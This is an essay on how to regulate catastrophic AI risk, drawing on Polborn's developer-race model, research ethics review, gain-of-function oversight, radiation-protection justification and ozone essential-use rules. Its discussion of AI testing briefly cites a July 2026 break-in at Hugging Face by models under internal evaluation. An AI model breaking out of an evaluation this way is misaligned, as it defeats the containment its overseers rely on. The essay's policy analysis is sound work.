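Developers already compete without a price on risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this leads those with the most valuable uses to take the most risk. In the model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the developer's chance of winning. But if the developer with the loosest restrictions passes an unknown danger threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe.

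Because the risk depends only on the loosest developer, any stricter developer can relax its restrictions to the same level without adding risk. Doing so improves its chance of winning, so all the developers end up equally loose, even if they value winning very differently. How safe they can remain depends only on the developer that values winning most.

Polborn works out a case in which danger rises in proportion to looseness. Let N be the number of developers and π the value of winning to the keenest of them, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Let α measure how strongly looser restrictions improve the odds of winning. In the safest outcome that competition allows, the probability of catastrophe is

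1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)].

Suppose a vaccine developer and an advertising company compete, and α is 3. If both had a π of 0.01, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.7 percent. If the advertising company's π is 0.1, the probability rises to 6.7 percent, and the vaccine developer adopts the same loose restrictions as its competitor. If α is also raised to 30, which makes a small technical lead nearly decisive, the probability reaches 42 percent, even though the advertising company values avoiding the catastrophe ten times as much as winning.

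In the model, the risk is highest with two competitors, as long as nobody values winning more than avoiding the catastrophe. With α at 3, going from two developers to five lowers the probability of catastrophe from 6.7 to 4.5 percent, because each has less to gain from being slightly looser. More developers increased the danger in the unilateralist's curse because they made independent errors of judgement, whereas here everyone agrees on the odds.

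Polborn assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If it required investment, developers that cared much less about winning might stay safer than the rest. The developers keenest to win would then take the risk, and their work might not be the work that benefits other people most.

Tradable allowances would make this kind of danger worse. Suppose two developers each have an allowance to operate at a looseness of 5, and one sells 3 units to the other. Their allowances still add up to 10, but the looser developer is now at 8. In Polborn's proportional case, the probability of catastrophe rises by 60 percent, and the seller's extra caution doesn't offset it. To control such a danger, a regulator has to set the same maximum for every developer and forbid them to trade it.

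## When are research risks reasonable in relation to their benefits?

Before medical researchers test a drug or take extra blood from a patient, a committee has to judge whether the risks are worth taking. American law calls this committee an institutional review board, and many other countries call it a research ethics committee. These boards have weighed risk against benefit for decades without putting a price on either or selling the right to put people at risk, so their method might suit a regulator that distrusts both developers' estimates and markets.

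### The rule and its sources

The rule goes back to the trial of German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of that trial, limits an experiment's risk to what "the humanitarian importance of the problem" can justify. It forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the doctors are also subjects. It also requires that the results be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study", according to the trial record reproduced by the Mazal Library.

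The World Medical Association adopted a similar rule in its *Declaration of Helsinki* in 1964 and has revised the Declaration many times, most recently in 2024. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* explains that the Declaration permits research on people only if the importance of its objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them. Under the 2024 revision, researchers should also consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed, according to the American Medical Association.

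In *The Belmont Report* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 1979), a national commission set out the principles behind the rule. The commission warned that "balanced" and "favorable ratio" are metaphors, and that boards can rarely calculate whether the benefits justify the risks. It still wanted boards to gather the evidence systematically and to look for other ways of obtaining the same benefits. Risks to the people in the study normally carry special weight, but benefits to others can sometimes justify those risks if researchers protect the subjects' rights.

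HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) sets the rule that binds American boards today. A board may approve a study only if the risks to subjects are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects", and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. In weighing the risks, the board must not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge.

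The exclusion of long-range effects applies only to risks. If a study might reveal how a virus evades a vaccine, a board can count the potential help to vaccine makers as a benefit, but can't count potential misuse by a terrorist as a risk. The regulation's example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, which suggests that the drafters wanted to stop boards from blocking research with unwelcome conclusions. But when research could help someone cause a catastrophe, the exclusion leaves out the most important risk.

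### How a board decides

The board first makes sure the researchers have removed unnecessary risk. Under the regulation, researchers should use procedures that patients are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment whenever appropriate. If a patient needs a blood test anyway, the researchers may be able to study some of that blood instead of drawing more.

Next, the board examines the study's procedures one by one. *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* (Weijer, 2004) describes a method for this called component analysis, which separates procedures that might help the patient, such as a new drug, from those that serve only to answer the research question, such as an extra blood test.

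A procedure that might help the patient must meet the standard of clinical equipoise, which means that expert doctors disagree about which treatment is best. This protects patients from receiving a treatment that the profession already knows is worse. A procedure done only for research can't benefit the patient, so its risk must be as low as sound science allows and reasonable in relation to the knowledge gained. If the patient can't consent, that risk can be at most slightly higher than the risks of daily life.

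Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012) explain in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* that procedures should be judged separately so that the benefits of one are not used to justify the risks of another. Suppose researchers want to test a drug on 200 unconscious patients with severe pneumonia. Experts disagree about the drug, but the researchers expect it to save four of the patients. The researchers also want to take a piece of lung from each patient, purely to study the disease, and this biopsy kills one patient in 200.

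Taken as a whole, the study saves four lives and causes one expected death, which looks acceptable. Under component analysis, the drug passes but the biopsy fails, because the biopsy doesn't benefit the patients and is far riskier than daily life. The board can approve the drug trial without the biopsy, which gives patients the drug's full benefit and avoids the biopsy's risk of death.

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a rival method, the net risks test, because they found the line between the two kinds of procedure unclear. The board asks whether each procedure's possible benefit to the patient makes up for its risk. Any risk left over is a net risk, which must be low and justified by the study's value to society. The biopsy fails this test too, with a net risk of 1 in 200. Weijer and Paul Miller rejected the test in *Refuting the net risks test* (2007).

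The last step in Wendler and Franklin Miller's test is to add up the net risks of all the procedures and check that the total isn't excessive. Ten procedures that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might all pass individually, but together they expose each patient to a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

Doctors may not impose any net risk on a patient in ordinary care, but researchers may if the risk is low enough, as *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains. Relias Media's *Weigh risks/benefits under component analysis model* reports that a committee advising HHS recommended component analysis for research on children so that review boards could approve some procedures in a trial and reject others.

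Annette Rid and Wendler later expanded the net risks test into seven steps. In the sixth, as Bernabe and colleagues describe it, the board asks whether the benefits of other procedures justify a procedure's net risk. This makes sense for procedures that doctors can't separate, though it seems to contradict the verdict on the biopsy. If doctors needed the biopsy to find a safe dose of the drug, a board that refused the biopsy would have to refuse the drug as well.

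None of these methods lets a board determine how much risk a given amount of knowledge is worth. In *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler complain that boards rely on intuition and so can overlook the available data on how dangerous a procedure is.

Bernabe and colleagues think boards are trying to do too many jobs at once. They would have the researchers or their sponsor identify the possible harms and benefits, and leave the board to evaluate them and decide. To make the evaluation more explicit, a board could score each option on several criteria and weight the scores by importance. In their example, a new psychiatric drug gets 276 points across six criteria and the standard drug gets 296. If the board halved the weight on secondary psychological problems, the two would tie at 256. Bernabe and colleagues would have a divided board use the scores to find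 which weights its members disagree about, but not to make the decision for them.

### A test that each study passes or fails

A review board judges each study by itself. If one trial is expected to save two lives for each expected death, and another is expected to save a thousand, the board may approve both. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, calls this standard internal proportionality and contrasts it with external proportionality, which compares a study with the other studies people could do instead. External proportionality is close to ranking uses by benefit per unit of risk.

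Steel takes the risk-benefit ratio literally, dividing the expected net harm to participants' health by the expected net benefit to everyone else's. He argues that a study is proportionate if this ratio is below 1, provided that the study also meets the usual requirements of consent, scientific validity and a limit on the risk to each participant.

This standard is easy to meet when a few volunteers take risks to help millions of patients. Steel's main example is a proposal, made early in the Covid-19 pandemic, to deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines sooner. Suppose 100 volunteers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and a successful trial would save 10,000 lives. The trial causes 0.01 expected deaths, so it breaks even if its chance of success is one in a million. Critics who called such trials very unlikely to speed up a vaccine had therefore not shown that the risks were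 disproportionate.

However, nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance of success from a one-in-a-billion chance. The same arithmetic would let an AI developer justify almost any small risk by citing a possible cure for cancer. An AI catastrophe does remove one source of the imbalance, because the millions or billions of people who could benefit also bear the risk.

Steel thinks boards shouldn't rank studies, partly because volunteers and researchers should be free to choose which ones they work on or join. A volunteer whose mother had dementia may prefer a dementia study to a heart study that would do more good, and a researcher may care most about a rare disease. Boards also see only one proposal at a time, and if they reject a weak study, they can't order anyone to carry out a better one. Steel thinks large funders should compare studies instead, since they see many proposals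 and can move their money.

Like a funder, a regulator with a risk budget can compare applications, and if it refuses one, it can allow that risk for another. The argument from freedom is also weaker here, because a developer that prefers a less useful project uses up part of the budget for a risk that the public bears, whereas volunteers in a dementia study take most of the risk themselves.

Consent also supports Steel's choice of 1 as the threshold. He thinks it would be insulting to stop informed adults from accepting a modest risk that brings others a larger benefit. The people an AI catastrophe would kill haven't volunteered, so this argument is no reason to approve a use of AI whose benefits only just exceed its harms.

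Consent isn't enough in medicine either. *The social value of clinical research* argues that committees should reject a trial with no expected value to society even if volunteers are willing to join. Most agencies also refuse to count participants' fees as a benefit of the research, according to *Pesticide Testing on Human Subjects*, which discusses healthy volunteers who swallow or absorb pesticides. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't make a reckless project acceptable by paying the public a dividend.

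### Bystanders

Suppose a volunteer catches tuberculosis in an experiment and infects a neighbour. The neighbour is not a research subject under the American regulation, which defines a human subject as a living person about whom the researchers obtain information through contact or intervention, or whose identifiable private information or tissue they use. The rule on reasonable risk covers only "risks to subjects", so a board that follows its wording has no duty to protect the neighbour.

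This gap is separate from the exclusion of long-range effects, which concerns what people later do with the knowledge. Here the neighbour falls ill because of the experiment itself. If a dangerous experiment on a virus in a sealed laboratory has no human subjects, the regulation doesn't apply to it, even if an escape could start a pandemic.

Some ethicists still count risks to bystanders. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*, which considers trials that deliberately infect volunteers with the disease, compares the benefits to society with the risks to participants and bystanders. It treats a favourable ratio as necessary but not sufficient for such a trial. In Steel's formula, harm to bystanders reduces the benefit to society, so curing one person can offset infecting another.

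Research ethics has a standard for people who can't consent. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* reviews the guidelines on when researchers may proceed without consent, and all of them require the risk to be no more than minimal. Under the American regulation, risk is minimal if the potential harm is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations.

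Applied to AI, this standard works badly for catastrophes because it measures the risk to each person. Shulman and Thornley, comparing catastrophic risk with road deaths, put an American's chance of dying in a car accident at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. The million-death attack would kill about one person in 8,200, so its chance would have to reach 82 percent a year before the average person's risk from it matched the American's risk on the road.

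One unit of extinction risk adds only a hundredth of each person's risk of dying on the road, but it amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. A limit on individual risk therefore has to be combined with a limit on total risk. Medical boards seldom need a limit on total risk, because a trial that goes wrong can usually harm only the few hundred people in it.

### Research that could start a pandemic

Research on dangerous pathogens is the closest science has come to weighing a possible catastrophe against the value of knowledge. In 2011, two laboratories announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters hoped the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent.

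The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that experiments that create new pandemic viruses failed the standards of the Nuremberg Code. They thought scientists could get most of the benefits more safely, such as by studying single viral proteins that can't cause an infection, or by comparing strains that already circulate. In their view, a scientist who wants to create such a virus has to show what this adds to the safer work.

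Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that the critics had greatly overestimated the chance of an accident by ignoring the extra protections in laboratories like his. Defenders also argued that the alternatives can't show whether a set of mutations lets the virus spread, because a protein in a dish may behave differently from a whole virus in a living animal.

The reply about accidents depends on the laboratory's own account of its safety, and a very low risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument for it. The reply about alternatives is scientifically stronger, but it doesn't settle whether to do the experiment. Suppose the ferret work would save 100 lives and cause 20 expected deaths, while safer studies would save 90 lives and cause 0.2 expected deaths. The safer studies don't answer the same question, but choosing the ferret work over them would save 10 more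 lives and cause 19.8 more expected deaths.

The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and commissioned a large assessment of its risks and benefits, which the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific completed in 2016. In 2017, the government introduced a review framework for federally funded work expected to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no feasible alternative was equally effective and less risky.

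The words "equally effective" make the second condition easy to satisfy. In the example, the safer studies carry 1 percent of the ferret work's risk but yield only 90 percent of its benefit, so the second condition wouldn't rule out the ferret work. The first condition wouldn't either, since the ferret work saves five lives for each expected death. A reviewer would have to compare the ferret work's extra benefit with its extra risk to see the problem.

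Neither the assessment nor the framework produced an accepted way to measure the benefits. Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, write that nobody had adopted a method for assessing public health benefits. These benefits take a long time to appear, are very uncertain, reach some countries more than others and depend on technical details that experts dispute. As a result, Greene and Casagrande find, scientists often describe them too vaguely to be compared with the risks.

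They propose estimating, in words rather than numbers, the greatest public health benefit a project could be expected to have. Funding for their framework ran out before they could circulate it widely among experts, but even a rough upper limit of this kind could be useful. If an experiment carries 100 expected deaths and could save at most 50 lives, a reviewer can reject it without knowing the true benefit. An upper limit of 5,000 lives would help the reviewer little, because the true figure might still be 10.

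An upper limit on benefits is no basis for ranking the projects that remain. A project that could save at most 5,000 lives may save fewer than one that could save at most 1,000. Ranking by upper limits would also lead scientists who want approval to prefer vaguer proposals with higher limits.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or contagious, until officials had written a stricter policy. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2017 framework did not cover. That gap is much larger in AI, where private companies train the most powerful models.

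### Training a frontier model as an experiment

The American regulation would hardly apply to a frontier model. It covers only research with human subjects that the federal government conducts, supports or chooses to regulate. If a university used a federal grant to study whether volunteers with a chatbot could plan a laboratory procedure, the regulation would count the volunteers as subjects, but not the people whom a terrorist might later kill with a chatbot's help.

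The Belmont Report left social experiments to a later commission because its principles might not suit them. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has since argued that introducing a risky new technology is a kind of social experiment. He has proposed conditions for it modelled on research ethics, including containing the danger, starting small and monitoring the results.

The duty to remove unnecessary risk is the easiest to apply to AI. Suppose a developer's programme would save 40 lives a year through vaccine design. Training adds 4 units of risk of the million-death attack, release to licensed laboratories adds 1, and a test of the model's hacking ability on the open internet adds 3. The whole programme would save 40 lives and cause 8 expected deaths. But if a sealed simulation would reveal nearly as much as the open test and add only 0.1 unit, the little extra information from the open test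 would have to justify 2.9 more expected deaths. A board that judged each procedure separately would refuse the open test, however great the benefit of the vaccines.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why tests need this scrutiny. The models involved were in an internal evaluation, and nobody outside OpenAI stood to gain from the break-in. A reviewer could have asked beforehand whether the evaluation needed models that capable and what safeguards would keep them off the internet.

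Training a model has no benefit apart from the model's later uses, so it would always fail if a board judged it alone, as would a biopsy that doctors need in order to give a drug safely. Before training begins, the board would have to judge it together with the uses it makes possible, as Rid and Wendler's sixth step allows.

The baseline is also harder to choose. Weijer points out that intensive care patients are already in great danger, and that trial treatments should be about as good as the ones they would receive anyway. A trial may therefore add very little risk, and patients should decide whether to join based on the difference it would make. AI companies reason the same way when they compare their models with what competitors already offer. But unlike the patients' illnesses, which researchers didn't cause, the competitors' models exist because other developers made the same argument.

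The regulation defines research as systematic work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and much of what a training run produces is also not knowledge of this kind. If a company keeps its findings secret, it gains a product, and the public gains whatever benefit the product provides. A board could still count that benefit, but it would have to rely on the company's estimate. Medical boards use that kind of estimate only for a drug's value to the patient.

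Research subjects can leave a study at any time without penalty, but nobody can withdraw from the risk of an engineered pandemic, so individual consent to that risk is impossible. In such cases, van de Poel would rely on approval by democratically legitimate bodies. The rule on reasonable risk doesn't determine whether it is fair for a majority to accept such a risk on behalf of people who object.

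Independent review could carry over from medical research to AI, where it would change more than it does in medicine. Under the HHS regulation, university officials may stop a study that the review board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. The board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm, and must review most of the riskier studies at least once a year. At Anthropic, the company's own officers approve the Risk Report, usually without having to seek outside review, whereas a board with the powers of an ordinary hospital ethics committee could refuse to approve it.

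Such a board would still approve or reject one programme at a time. Like any pass-or-fail test, this doesn't limit the total risk, and it gives the board no way to choose between programmes that pass when their combined risk exceeds the risk budget.

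## How does radiation protection decide whether a use is justified?

Radiation regulators begin by asking whether a whole kind of activity should exist, whereas an ethics board judges a study that somebody has already designed. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations many countries write into law, made the regulators' question one of its basic principles in 1977.

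### The three principles

Under the principle of justification, an activity that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm. The principle of optimisation then requires whoever runs the activity to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Dose limits cap what any one person may receive, which protects people who would otherwise lose out so that others can gain. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* connects the limits with what risk is tolerable, and optimisation with what is reasonable given economic, social and environmental factors.

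Regulators express these doses in sieverts. According to *Radiation protection at CERN* (Forkel-Wirth, Roesler and colleagues, 2013), a dose of one sievert gives a person about a 5 percent chance of developing cancer. The average person receives 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. The usual limit on additional exposure is 1 millisievert a year for the public, and 20 for radiation workers in the European Union and Switzerland. A year at the public limit therefore adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of cancer, and a year at the workers' limit adds about 1 in 1,000.

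A low dose can't make up for a lack of benefit. Suppose 10 million people wear a radioactive badge that glows in the dark and gives each of them 0.01 millisieverts a year, a hundredth of the public limit. Each wearer's added risk of cancer is only 1 in 2 million, but together they can expect five extra cancers a year. If the manufacturer cut the dose by 90 percent, the badge would still cause one cancer every two years, and ordinary luminous paint would make it glow just as well. The badge would satisfy the dose limit, and after the cut it might satisfy optimisation too, so only the justification principle would rule it out.

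### Toys, shoes and smoke alarms

International safety standards treat radioactive material in toys and jewellery as frivolous and therefore unjustified at any dose. British regulations also prohibit adding radioactive substances to some goods (Mayall, 2023, *Application of the principle of Justification*).

Shoe-fitting machines took longer to disappear. From the 1920s, many shops had an X-ray machine that showed customers the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. American states began to ban them in the 1950s. The machines exposed shop staff and customers, many of them children, to X-rays, and an assistant could learn nearly as much by pressing on the toe of the shoe.

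Regulators in many countries allowed household smoke alarms that contain a little radioactive americium. The americium makes the air in a small chamber conduct electricity, and smoke weakens the current, which sets off the alarm. Suppose these alarms save 100 lives a year in 10 million homes and give each of the 25 million residents a dose of 0.0001 millisieverts a year. They would then cause about one cancer every eight years. A toy that gave the same people the same dose would do the same harm, but the radioactive material would add nothing of value to the toy.

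The case for these alarms depends on the alternatives. Other alarms detect smoke with a beam of light and need no radioactive material. If they would save 98 of the 100 lives, the radioactive alarms would save only two more, which is still far more than their radiation would take. If the light-beam alarms would save all 100, the radioactive ones would have no added benefit and should fail the test, just as the toy does.

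### A reactor design in Britain

In the United Kingdom, regulations from 2004 require the government to judge whether each new "class or type of practice" is justified before anyone introduces it. According to Mayall, an applicant usually sets out the benefits and harms, the authority checks the application, consults interested parties and weighs the net benefit, and the government or a regulator then decides. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero lists applications and decisions in its *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013, last updated December 2025).

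In July 2024, the Nuclear Industry Association applied for a decision on whether a small nuclear reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR was justified. World Nuclear News' *UK justification decision sought for Rolls-Royce SMR* reports that this was the first application for a British reactor design, and that the association claimed the benefits would "far outweigh" any risks. The environment secretary, whose department is not responsible for energy policy, made the decision with advice from the nuclear, health, food and environmental regulators.

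The UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* reports that a public consultation in late 2025 drew 50 responses. About a fifth of respondents thought the reactor belonged to an existing class because it resembles larger reactors that the government had already justified. The government disagreed because no small modular reactor operates in the country and the design differs from the larger ones. It dropped a planned second consultation on its proposed decision because it judged that the benefits clearly outweighed the harms. The UK government (2026) published its approval on 13 March.

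The main benefits are low-carbon electricity, a more secure energy supply and jobs. The first project could power the equivalent of up to three million homes. For the harms, the government assumed an average worker dose of 10 millisieverts a year, half the legal limit, and public doses of less than 1 millisievert. It also cited a study finding that a large nuclear accident in Britain could cost tens of billions of pounds. The chapter on economic effects calls the risk of such an accident low but doesn't give a probability.

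As with Anthropic's risk ratings, "low" covers a wide range. If an accident would cost £50 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year is an expected loss of £5 million a year for each reactor, while a 1 in 10 million chance is an expected loss of £5,000. The reactor might be justified in either case, but a regulator couldn't rank it against other sources of electricity without knowing which figure was closer.

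The approval also applies to the class of reactor, not to a set number of reactors. Officials may consider whether building several would change the balance, but the decision does not limit their combined risk.

In July 2026, a House of Lords committee debated the regulations that would give the decision legal effect. Hansard's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that no speaker opposed them. The minister stressed that the decision did not authorise anyone to build a reactor, because each project would still need a site licence, environmental permits and planning consent. She added that the government considers cost-effectiveness separately.

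Baroness Grender, who supported the regulations, asked how the government would stop the reactor programme from slowing renewable energy and storage. She was asking whether the same money and attention could do more good elsewhere, which a test of whether benefits exceed harms can't determine. The minister replied that renewables remained a priority and that the regulations were narrow.

### Weaknesses of the justification test

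"More good than harm" is hard to apply without an agreed way to measure good. ICRP set up a group to work out how to apply the principle (*Task Group 124*). The group's questions include how to value health, economic and social benefits, how to compare them with harm from radiation, how to balance individual rights against the common good, and who should make the final decision. According to ICRP's 2023 poster on the group, its report will aim to clarify what "more good than harm" means in society today.

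The group held workshops in May and November 2023, but as of September 2026 ICRP's page on the group listed no draft report. ICRP introduced the principle nearly fifty years ago, and regulators are still waiting for its guidance on how to weigh benefits against harms. An AI regulator that adopted the principle would still need a way to measure benefit.

A government also seems unlikely to refuse many applications for things it wants. In 2021 the British state awarded a grant of up to £210 million for the Rolls-Royce reactor. A state-owned company later chose the firm as its preferred partner, and the government announced a site for the first project in November 2025, while the consultation was still open. The approval may have been right, but refusing would have been expensive and embarrassing. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if ministers had already invested in a developer or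 promised its system to hospitals.

Older practices can escape the test. In Britain, a practice counts as new only if nobody carried it out there before 6 February 2018. The government can review an older practice if new information emerges about how well it works or what harm it does, but the practice continues in the meantime. The principle's unsolved difficulties, according to Mayall, include practices established before it covered them and activities whose benefits come early but whose harms, such as radioactive waste, come mostly later. An AI law with a similar cut-off date would exempt the products most widely used when it took effect.

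### Optimisation and the American proposal

Once a practice is justified, optimisation requires someone to decide when further protection is no longer worth its cost. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changes to its radiation rules that include an example of such a limit. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports the figure as $5,200 per person-rem, which is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person. At a 5 percent chance of cancer per sievert, that comes to $10.4 million per cancer avoided, close to the value that American agencies put on a life. Using one such figure everywhere would apply the equimarginal principle to spending on safety.

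Yet the proposal would remove the ALARA requirement. The NRC was responding to President Trump's May 2025 order to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. The agency argues that ALARA is too subjective and leads to overcautious decisions about very low doses. Fortune (2026) reports that the existing dose limits would stay. AIP explains that workplaces with doses below the annual limit of 5 rem would no longer have to reduce them as far as reasonably achievable. They would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem.

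The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase in exposure of about 2,000 person-rems a year, or roughly one extra cancer, would cancel out that saving. Exposure may not rise that much. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that existing licence holders could keep their current programmes but wouldn't have to.

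Public comment closed on 31 August, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC expects to finalise the rule within months and that the US Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

A risk budget for AI would have the same gap if it had limits but no duty to optimise. Suppose a developer is allowed 10 units of risk of the million-death attack and could remove 4 of them with a precaution that costs $1 million a year. At $10 million per expected death, the precaution is worth $40 million a year to society. But a developer already within its allowance has no reason to pay for the precaution unless the law requires it or the developer can sell the spare units.

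### How much risk reduction is reasonable for AI?

Britain's nuclear regulator requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was stricter and would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this standard was unworkable because it left no room to consider cost.

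They base their argument on the history of medical devices. An international standard had allowed manufacturers to weigh costs, though it strongly favoured reducing risk. In 2010 the Commission objected, and a later version ruled out economic considerations in Europe. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. One consultant advised companies to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so a rule that was meant to be strict had encouraged companies to hide trade-offs they were still making.

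Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced the concept of reasonableness and required developers to be more open about costs and benefits. They also wanted guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected, since deciding how much risk is acceptable involves value judgments. One objection is that "reasonable" lets a developer call any expensive precaution unreasonable. A regulator can limit this by publishing a price for each unit of risk. If a unit costs society $10 million and the regulator gives risk reduction three times the weight of cost, a developer would have to spend up to $30 million to remove a unit.

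European medical device law instead requires risk to be reduced "as far as possible", which it defines as without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. This can require the wrong precaution. Suppose an AI system saves 100 lives a year and adds 5 units of risk, a ratio of 20. A filter would remove 4 units but also block work that saves 75 of those lives. The ratio would rise to 25, so the rule would require the filter. But if society values avoiding one unit of risk as much as saving 10 lives, the filter gives up 75 lives for a risk reduction worth 40. The regulator should compare the benefit lost to the filter with the risk it removes, not look at the average ratio of what is left.

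### An AI version of the procedure

To apply the British procedure to AI, a government would first have to define classes of practice. A workable class would specify the purpose, the users, the model's level of dangerous ability and the protections around it. One example is vaccine design by licensed laboratories, using monitored access to a model that scores below a set level on tests of pathogen design. A class as broad as "chatbots" could allow a far more dangerous model to be used under an old approval, but if each class covered only one version of one model, developers would have to reapply every few weeks. The government could instead require a new approval once a model's test scores passed a set level.

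A developer could apply, as could an industry association, which is what happened with the reactor, or a group of hospitals that wanted to use the system. Hospitals would know more than a company with a product to sell about the likely health benefits, and would probably have less reason to exaggerate them. A department that neither promotes nor buys AI should make the decision, with advice from health, security and technical agencies.

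The applicant would have to estimate how much more benefit the use would bring than the safest substitute, measured in final results such as lives saved, and the total risk if the use grew as large as planned. It would also need a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

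Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Many AI safety cases rely on tests of a finished model just before its release, whereas older industries build the argument from the start of design until the system is retired. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. An AI applicant should therefore submit the first version of its safety case before training begins.

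The government should reopen a decision when it learns something important about the benefits or the harms, as the British regulations allow. For AI, the reasons could include a failed safeguard, a newly discovered dangerous ability, a safer substitute or benefits far below the applicant's estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a reason to review any approval for the models involved. AI changes much faster than reactor design, so approvals could expire after a year or two unless the applicant renewed them with evidence of actual results.

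The first of two invented applications to illustrate the procedure is the general model for vaccine design from the earlier example, which adds 10 units of risk. It saves 100 more lives than the narrower model and causes 8 more expected deaths, so it passes the justification test. The next step is optimisation. If tighter access controls would remove 3 units for $12 million a year, they cost $4 million per unit and the regulator should require them. But a regulator with a limited risk budget might prefer the narrower model, because other uses might save more lives with the risk it avoids.

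The other applicant wants to offer the same general model to the public to write birthday greetings. The service would add 0.1 units of risk, or 0.1 expected deaths a year, which costs society $1 million. A small, harmless model would write almost equally good greetings, so the gain from using the more powerful one is worth only $200,000 a year. The government should refuse, even though the service adds a hundredth of the risk of the vaccine project and would fit easily into any allowance. The company could offer the service with the small model instead, and customers would lose very little.

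Parts of this procedure have parallels in AI policy. The Commission's draft AI Act judged whole categories of systems in advance and prohibited some, such as manipulative ones. However, it sorted them by risk and did not require evidence that each new category had a net benefit. Safety cases, which come from nuclear regulation, belong to a later stage than justification. A developer could use one to show that the greetings service was acceptably safe without showing that it had any benefit.

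### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear regulators can check doses much more easily than an AI regulator could check catastrophic risk. The dose used in legal limits has to be calculated. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues explain that nobody can measure it directly, because it adjusts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of different organs. But a worker can wear a dosimeter that gives a cautious estimate of it, whereas no instrument can measure how much of its risk allowance an AI model has used.

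This problem affects justification less than it affects limits. The government can refuse the greetings service knowing only that the service's extra benefit is tiny and probably outweighed by its risk, but to enforce an allowance of 10 units, it has to tell 10 units from 15. Nobody could measure the reactor's risk of a serious accident in advance either, so the government had to rely on the design and on experience with similar reactors. AI developers have much less experience to draw on.

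A reactor also has a fairly fixed purpose. The Rolls-Royce design can supply heat, electricity or both, but its owner can't switch it to an unrelated use. A model approved for vaccine design could write greetings or malware the next day, so the approval is effective only while the developer controls who uses the model and for what. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer keep people to the approved purpose. Approving uses one at a time would also miss any danger that comes from the model itself.

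Finally, an approved AI use can spread much faster than an approved reactor. Each new reactor needs a site, a licence and years of construction, which gives regulators time to notice that the total risk is growing. A software company can add a million users in a week without further approval. An approval for AI would therefore have to limit the risk the whole class may add, which the British reactor decision did not need to do.

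## Can uses be rationed by need instead of by ratio?

The justification test still requires someone to weigh good against harm. A regulator who can't do that reliably could sort uses by need instead, and allow a dangerous technology only for purposes that society can't do without and can't achieve more safely. Governments have rationed chemicals this way since the 1990s under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

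### The essential-use test

The treaty's members agreed to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1992 the members decided that a country could ask for an exception only for an essential use, as defined in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. An essential use must be either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, which includes "cultural and intellectual aspects". It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

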